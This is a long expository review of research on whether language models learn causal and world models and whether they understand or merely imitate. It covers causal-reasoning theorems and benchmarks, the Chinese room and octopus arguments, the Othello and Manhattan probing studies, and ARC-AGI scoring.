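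In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that when an LLM answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the relevant causal fact, and the model learned the correlation between the words that state it. For example, it could learn that "smoking" and "cancer" often appear on either side of "causes". They conclude that LLMs recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal" themselves. If they are right, LLMs could still answer a huge number of causal questions correctly, because people have written about so many causes, but would fail on systems that nobody has described.

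Lampinen and colleagues tested something close to this prediction. Each round of their experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. An expert program forced each variable in turn and recorded the effects on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and forced the variable that would best achieve it. A transformer-based agent learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without taking any actions itself during training. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

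The researchers then let the agent act in systems where E depended most strongly on D. It carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent received a list of the five that mattered and learned to experiment only on those, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

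They also gave a text version of a different puzzle to Chinchilla, which had only been pretrained. One object earns a reward because it is the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the player must experiment to find out which feature counts. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the feature that counted was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could solve rounds in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

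These results show that passive training can teach a method for finding new causes, as well as the particular causes in the training data. They do not refute the theorem, because the recordings contained an expert's interventions, and the agent had to intervene for itself when tested. In the coin worlds, this kind of training would not reveal which world an agent was in, but it could teach the agent to force X and see what happened. The systems were also small and free of loops, with far fewer possible experiments than an economy or a cell offers.

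Felin and Holweg raise a related objection, that people approach the world with causal expectations while LLMs only relate inputs to outputs. Kempt and Lavie (2026) answer in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that models which reason in writing can correct their own mistakes, so they may be capable of more than this contrast implies. That is a fair point about reasoning, but self-correction alone would not identify the right coin world. The model would also need an assumption or an experiment.

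A model trained by trial and error can learn from experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore put reinforcement learning on the level of doing. They put supervised and unsupervised learning on the level of seeing, as does *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). A coding model that changes one line and runs the tests sees the result of its own intervention. Pearl's 2018 description of machine learning as "almost exclusively" statistical therefore does not fit the way developers now train leading models. But an agent can experiment only on what it can change, so a coding model could learn a great deal about a program by running it millions of times without learning anything new about a disease.

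### What capable agents must have learned

Another line of research starts from the finished agent instead of its training data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that continues to make good decisions after its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of the agent's architecture or training method. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

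The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions, and the coin worlds illustrate this. Suppose someone forces X to 1 and then, with a known probability p, also forces Y to 0, and an agent has to guess Y. In world 1, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8 × (1 − p), so the agent should guess 1 until p reaches 0.375, and 0 after that. In world 2, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − p), so it should guess 0 for any p above zero. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can calculate that the chance that Y is 1 after someone forces X to 1 is 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The observer can therefore get causal information from the agent's guesses, whether or not anything inside the agent looks like a causal diagram.

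The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, including changes to variables it cannot see, though it may know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, as when a doctor diagnoses patients but does not treat them. The proof excludes a few finely balanced systems in which a cause never affects the best decision. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes would still have learned part of the model.

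The theorem does not show that training will produce a sufficiently capable system, although supporters of scaling could take it as evidence that such a system will learn causes. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, so an agent trained only on observations of the coin worlds could not meet their standard in both worlds. The theorem confirms Pearl's claim that a system needs causal knowledge to remain reliable when conditions change, but it refutes the idea that a system without a built-in causal model must lack this knowledge.

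Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals in several steps. Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare the chances of success. By giving an agent many choices of this kind, an observer can estimate the probability that a given action leads from one state of the world to another. The error of the estimate is at most

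√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.075. If n is 10,001 instead, the error is at most 0.0075. An agent that plans far ahead must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

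This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of an environment with finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly observed and stochastic settings. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

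A predictive model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the probable results of the agent's actions, but it may not show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not learn a predictive model. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan; that question requires research on what happens inside trained networks.

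This has mixed practical implications for the debate over compute. An agent cannot be this general without learning how its world works, so training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Richens and colleagues add that when an agent cannot feasibly learn such a model in advance, it will have to keep learning as it acts, and will be limited by how fast it can interact with the world.

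### Tests of causal reasoning

Zhijing Jin and colleagues created two early tests of causal reasoning in LLMs in 2023. CLadder covers association, intervention and counterfactuals. Corr2Cause, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, contains more than 200,000 problems. Each one lists correlations between variables with names such as A and B, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Because the names have no meaning, a model cannot answer by remembering facts about smoking or rain.

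Models at first scored close to random guessing on Corr2Cause, according to *Brain in a Vat* (2023). Extra training on similar problems helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or rephrased the questions, as the parrot argument predicts. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) then improved the results of five LLMs without changing their weights, in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. They divided each problem into the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causes and gave the model one step at a time. The gains survived new names and new phrasing. The models could follow the right procedure when it was given to them, so part of their earlier failure came from not finding it themselves.

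*METER* (2026) uses ordinary prose instead of abstract symbols. One medical problem requires the model to infer that a procedure to open a blocked artery would restore blood flow, and another requires it to infer what would have happened under different conditions. These problems test whether a model can apply the causal rules in a passage, which is useful but easier than discovering rules that nobody has written down.

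The most informative recent test requires models to discover causes for themselves. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing production systems such as greenhouses and data centres. Each system has about 25 controls, and the model gets 15 experiments to find the fault and recommend a repair. In each experiment, the model can measure 400 units as they are currently running or set any combination of controls on 400 new ones. The scenarios sound realistic, but *ACED* assigns each control's causal role at random, so a model cannot succeed by reciting facts from its training text. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement.

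On a set of 54 systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53 percent of attempts. It both repaired the system and explained the causes correctly in 43 percent, compared with 32 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4 percent. Success depended heavily on the type of fault. The table shows how often three models found a working repair.

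| What makes the fault hard to find | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| A control improves the reported result but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

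The third row is closest to Pearl's concern. In these systems, a model that relied on the observed correlation would move the control in the wrong direction, but Astra found a working repair in more than half of them. This is good evidence against the claim that LLMs can only repeat known causal facts.

Astra's repairs are weaker evidence of skill, because a simple script was about as good at finding them. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested them in that order, and repaired 51 percent of the systems. Testing random controls repaired 13 percent. However, the script could not explain the causes well.

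Many of the failures also seem to have had little to do with understanding causation. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in about 90 percent of their attempts, but often missed the right dose or a second control. Models normally saw only their latest result and own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history of its experiments, the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41 percent in its first run to 56 percent. They caution that further experiments are needed to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

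In a second set of problems, the question named the causal effect or decision to analyze, and the best models did much better. With a setup that separated planning from analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94 percent of the main questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90 percent, although it had failed almost completely at repairs. As of October 2026, the best models could usually work out an effect once they knew which one to look for, but they were much less reliable at deciding what to investigate.

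### Where the barrier remains

Without outside assumptions, more data or a larger network will not overcome Pearl's barrier between seeing and doing if the data is purely observational. Sales records, sensor logs and medical records from before anyone ran a trial are all examples. Video of the world is also largely observational, since it rarely records what an agent tried and why. So it makes sense that V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of robots' own actions as well as internet video.

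A model trained on text can avoid this barrier when people have tested a causal relationship and published the result, because it can learn the result by reading, as a student does. If nobody has tested it, the model has to rely on assumptions and analogies with known cases, or propose an experiment. Text also contains many mistaken causal claims that people inferred from correlations, so a model has to learn which reports to trust. Agents that learn by trial and error don't face the barrier wherever they can carry out the relevant experiments.

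Counterfactual questions are harder to answer than questions about interventions, because even perfect experiments leave some counterfactuals undetermined. The theorems about capable agents do not solve this problem, since the causal model in the 2024 proof can be used to answer questions about interventions but not every question about what would have happened to a particular person. People face the same limit. A court deciding whether a drug killed a patient relies on assumptions about how the drug works, and a machine could use those assumptions too.

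More compute can help a system choose better experiments, and it can sometimes replace a physical experiment with a simulation, if someone already knows the mechanism well enough to simulate it. Otherwise, the system has to wait for the result of the physical experiment, and more compute does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

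## Whether trained models understand or only imitate

A model that answers causal questions correctly might still be only imitating people who understand them. Whether it is depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word for at least three things. One is the conscious experience of grasping what a sentence means. Another is a connection between words and things, which lets someone who knows the word "coconut" pick one out on a beach. The third is an internal model of how something works that gives correct answers in new cases. People usually have all three, so those arguing about machines can easily switch from one meaning to another.

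More compute and data would affect the three kinds of understanding differently. Nobody has a test for conscious grasp, so no result could show that a larger model has more of it. More text does not put a system in contact with the things the text describes, although more images or robot experience might. Experiments can check whether a system has a usable internal model, and scaling should improve that model if Branwen is right that better prediction eventually requires understanding.

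### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about whether computers can consciously understand anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out the characters they specify, and passes back excellent answers. The people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle understands none of it, although he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

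The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system. No single brain cell understands English either, but perhaps Searle, the book and the notes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his memory would then hold a second system whose knowledge he couldn't reach. The story also leaves out how much work following the rules would take. A model of Chinchilla's size does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a man doing one operation per second would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token. Intuitions about what such a process would understand are hard to trust.

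Another reply would put the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. His answer seems right about conscious understanding, but the robot's words would now be connected to things in the world.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He also did not predict that computers would fail at any task. His Chinese room story assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it cannot be used to identify a task that a larger model would be unable to do. If he was right, a machine could run a hospital well without understanding any of the words it processed.

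### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did predict failures, in a 2020 argument built on a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen the islands. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can send back something encouraging. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

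Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. When they gave GPT-2 a message from someone being chased by a bear and asking what to do, its replies were useless.

Today's models give sensible advice about bears, and the simplest explanation is that they were trained on far more text, including survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, whereas the octopus had only the conversation of two people. Bender and Koller anticipated part of this reply. They had argued that a system trained on Java programs, without seeing what the programs do, could not learn to run them. Critics pointed out that published code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner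 could get some meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them, but said that it would then be learning from more than form. Ordinary text contains many similar pairings, such as recipes with descriptions of the results. So the argument may be sound about pure form but apply only weakly to LLMs.

The octopus cannot learn from text alone what its words refer to. Someone could likewise learn from descriptions how all the streets in a town connect and still not know which town it is. But a few examples may be enough to match a complete map to the right place, and developers now train many models on images as well as text. When GPT-6 Astra uses a robot arm to put a block in a bowl, its words "block" and "bowl" are connected to things in the ordinary sense.

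In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Kempt and Lavie accept this description of early LLMs but think it is misleading for models that reason in writing, because these models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output. They still expect such reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and contact with the world.

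### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a version of the octopus's situation small enough to inspect. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game from a list of the earlier moves, each written as a square, such as "C5". The training data did not include the board or the rules, and did not state which squares were neighbours.

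Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time after training on 20 million random legal games, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. The move lists give only the square where a player puts each disc, so the network must have computed which discs had changed colour. The simplest probes did badly at first because they were trained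 to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that simple probes succeed when they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore used its representation of the board to choose moves, even in situations far from its training.

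Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the internal representations of different models matched closely, and presented this as a counter-example to Bender and Koller. The match is good evidence that the models had found the same structure, but it does not connect any of them to a real board, because they had all learned from move lists.

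### The map of Manhattan

A network can make legal moves without a model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, although it has no information about the board.

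Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a good model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different situations, it should find continuations that are possible after only one of them (distinction).

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "NE". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible. But the transformer trained on random walks, which did best on the compression test,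 passed it only half the time.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by that network's answers to 6,400 requests for directions. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the street map.

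Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity, with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89 percent accuracy. When they changed the position represented in the network to an intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from that intersection. They also found that the network represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

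The network went wrong because it stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a journey was long and still far from its destination, a situation very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened. Another intersection's signal could then become the strongest, and the network would choose a turn that was legal there but not at its actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. They also explained many of the failures on the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test because the network made mistakes later, in the difficult continuations.

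The other two networks really did have poor maps. The table combines the results of both studies.

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Found the continuations that distinguish two situations | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Produced a valid route when 1% of turns were random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Intersections that a probe could identify reliably | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
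| Turns for which a probe found the next intersection | 24% | 12% | 89% |

The network that was best at finding shortest routes therefore had one of the worst maps. It had seen only efficient journeys, so training did little to teach it what happens after a wrong turn. The earlier conclusion was wrong about the network trained on random walks. That network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its location, so the fault was in how it used its knowledge. The difference matters to engineers because a bad map and a failure to track location need different repairs.

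### Planets and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, until it predicted the next position almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more, on a small number of correct answers, to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy for a network that already represented masses and distances.

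The network predicted the wrong forces. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and distances.

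A light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so nobody could work out its mass, or the full force on it, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each test orbit, so that only the effect of distance remained to be found, but the network still failed.

They also tried three LLMs from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law, but that is a different ability from noticing that it applies. But the sample was only five solar systems, and later models may do better.

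*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the transformer's design. The transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate word, so it had to learn from data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a system without accurate positions cannot calculate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numbers and added a little random noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

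The result depended on how many past positions each transformer was given. A transformer given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly, as Kepler did. One given only the last two represented the force almost exactly. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's location and speed, which determine its next movement in Newton's physics.

Both networks had a sound internal model, and the one based on ellipses made better predictions. Training that rewards only prediction therefore does not favor a representation of force when an ellipse predicts better. It is not clear that more compute for the same training would change this. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the representations barely helped a network learn which positions were close together, while using fewer intervals helped a great deal.

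These results qualify Rothschild's statement that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations. A small change in design was enough for a network to represent the force without built-in symbols or a formula for gravity. But the network did not produce an explicit law, and Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew what to look for.

### Puzzles of increasing size

Researchers can also test for understanding through a system's behavior, by checking whether it applies a rule to larger and larger problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models this way on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models solved small towers but began to fail at seven or eight rings. A tower of eight rings takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at about the fortieth. The models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard,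 although they had room to write more. The researchers saw this as a limit on reasoning.

Critics raised two main objections. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, so failing those shows nothing about reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that having to write out every move tests endurance more than understanding. It reports that several models were highly accurate on a tower of 15 rings, which takes 32,767 moves, when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves.

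The Apple researchers answered that the models failed long before they ran out of space. That is a good answer to the claim that the output was too long to fit, but early errors do not show that a model hasn't learned the rule. A model that has learned the rule but gets 1 percent of its moves wrong would complete all 255 moves for eight rings without error only about 8 percent of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten rings about three times in 100,000. Its first error would also usually come early. Occasional errors do not as easily explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, since errors alone would not make a model stop early.

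The short program doesn't settle the question either, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model may have memorized it. The experiments show that reasoning models of 2025 could produce a general rule but could not reliably carry it out step by step. People have the same difficulty, though most would make fewer mistakes on such a simple task if they worked carefully.

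### All 256 syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are Z". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. In June 2026, Dong, Jamnik and Liò tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256 forms (*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, 2026). The terms were ordinary words, compounds such as "City_Socrates", single letters or long random strings. A system that relied on the familiar meanings of words should do worse with letters and random strings. The table gives the number of correct results out of 256.

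| Wording | GPT-5-nano, correct answer | GPT-5-nano, correct answer and explanation | GPT-5, correct answer | GPT-5, correct answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Compound words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5 got every answer right with random strings, so it evidently did not depend on what the words meant. But its explanations for 25 of those answers were faulty. GPT-5-nano's explanations were worst with ordinary words, which suggests that familiar meanings sometimes interfered with its reasoning.

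Dong and colleagues conclude that more data and training cannot bring any such system up to the standard of symbolic logic. They argue that training stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent, so a system with perfect answers cannot correct its faulty explanations. But training reduces a loss, which can keep falling after every answer is right, and developers can also reward correct explanations directly. Dong and colleagues also argue that a language model's probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot give full probability to both "all A are C" and "some A are C" when both follow from the premises. This constraint applies to the next word in a sentence, but a model can judge the two conclusions separately and accept both.

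Dong and colleagues also experimented with Euler Net, a small network that reads syllogisms as pictures of circles. Its accuracy on random pictures rose from 56 to nearly 98 percent with repeated training on its mistakes. It could still misread incomplete circles, and they argue that nobody can train it on every possible odd picture. This is a reasonable point about guarantees, since a logician can prove that a symbolic program handles every syllogism correctly, but no number of passed tests can prove that about a network. A person's record can't prove that they will always reason correctly either, and a network could get every syllogism right without a proof that it will.

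The experiments with LLMs also do not measure scaling. They compare two models of unstated size, and the larger one did better overall. A limit would show up as errors that stop falling as size increases across many models. The only comparison over time that Dong and colleagues offer shows improvement. In their earlier tests, the best rate of correct answers with correct explanations was 47 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82 percent for a GPT-4 model. GPT-5 later reached 93 percent.

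### One model or many local rules

Accurate predictions can also come from many rules that each cover a small part of the problem. Researchers who examined the Othello network's internals found signs of this. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does not do this for the same pattern elsewhere on the board, whereas a person learns the rule for trapping discs once and applies it everywhere.

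Vafa and colleagues found a related shortcut in their 2025 study. When they trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had learned little more than their original task required. In the Manhattan network, intersections with the same legal turns also have similar representations. Beckmann and colleagues found that this arrangement develops early in training and later helps somewhat, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. A network that groups situations by what it can do next may therefore also have an accurate map.

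Each of the tests in these studies catches something that the others miss. Compression checks whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike, but a network with a good map can still fail. Changing one internal fact, as Li and colleagues did with a disc, shows whether the right consequences follow, but only if researchers can find where the network represents that fact. Asking a new question about a familiar world, such as the force on a planet whose path the network can predict, shows whether its knowledge extends beyond one task. A direct test for local rules would exclude a pattern from one part of the board during training and then present it there. Only a network with a general rule, rather than separate rules for each place, should handle it.

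The evidence on whether internal models become more coherent with scale is mixed. Yuan and Søgaard found that models predicted illegal Othello moves less often when they were larger or trained on more games. Networks without pretraining made illegal predictions 36 to 74 percent of the time after training on 2,000 random games, and less than 0.1 percent of the time after training on the full set of about 20 million. Predicting two moves in a row remained harder, with error rates of about 3 to 6 percent.

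In the Manhattan experiments, the type of route used for training mattered much more than the network's size. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a network on random walks, with representations about a quarter as wide as the original's. It handled 78 percent of journeys with forced detours, compared with 63 percent for the original, because it lost track of its location less often. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state did slightly better. Changing the data or the training objective can therefore improve an internal model when extra size does not.

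Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested LLMs on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave complete information. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues for each set, so it scored only 21 percent on compression. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 33 percent, although it was worse at solving the puzzles. Among the Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter version did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on both compression and distinction. The samples were small and all of these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models can also express their understanding of a problem in a form that is easier to check. GPT-6 Astra, for example, writes the rules of an unfamiliar game as code, which a person can read or run on new cases without having to find the rules among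 billions of weights.

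## How models cope with tasks unlike their training

A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game may have adapted to something new, or it may have trained on thousands of similar games. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to distinguish these possibilities. They are also the clearest case of a critic naming a barrier in advance and publishing a test that could prove him wrong.

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. A test of this efficiency has to limit how much built-in knowledge and practice can help. Chollet's puzzles therefore rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical, and each puzzle has its own rule.

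An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and a last grid for which the solver must produce the "after". One typical rule in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) is to remove everything except the largest shape. For example, the first grid might contain a red shape of nine squares, a blue one of four and a green one of two, with only the red shape left afterwards. This pair would also fit a rule of keeping whatever is red. But in the second pair, a blue shape of ten squares survives and a red one of three disappears, so a person soon tries size instead. The last grid contains a large yellow shape and several small ones. The solver must keep the yellow shape and clear the rest, even though yellow appears in none of the examples.

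### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for about five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the contests and tests companies' models. Scaling up pretraining barely raised scores, as he had expected. In 2024 the best contest score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent (ARC Prize, 2024). The main advance that year was training a network a little more on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

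Long written reasoning helped even more. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent at $200 per puzzle, and by June 2025 the released version scored 60.8 percent at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Llama 4 Maverick, which answers without such reasoning, scored 4.4 percent.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for those in the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning contest entry that year scored 24 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

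Practice may account for part of this progress. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those numbers for those colors, but nobody had told the model this, so it had probably seen many of the puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct solutions, which leaves a hidden puzzle new only in its details.

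Cognizant's researchers trained a network of 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone, using a design that preserves the layout of the grids. After about four hours on one graphics processor, it solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The network has skill but not much intelligence in Chollet's sense. A program can also get a modest score without learning from examples. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe a program with no neural network that solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each. Combined with the network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5 percent, better than either alone.

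### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the easier games as a demonstration. It uses 55 secret games to test companies' models and another 55 for its contest.

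The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, all of whom were playing the game for the first time. If they needed 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model earns 25 percent. If it needs 50, it earns 4 percent, and the official test stops a model at that point, five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, a model that completes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. A total of 25 percent could come from winning every game at half human speed or from winning a quarter of them at human speed, so the score is not the share of games won.

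The foundation says people can solve all the games, but a typical person doesn't finish every one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI estimated from the play records that the average tester scored 48 percent, although Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent.

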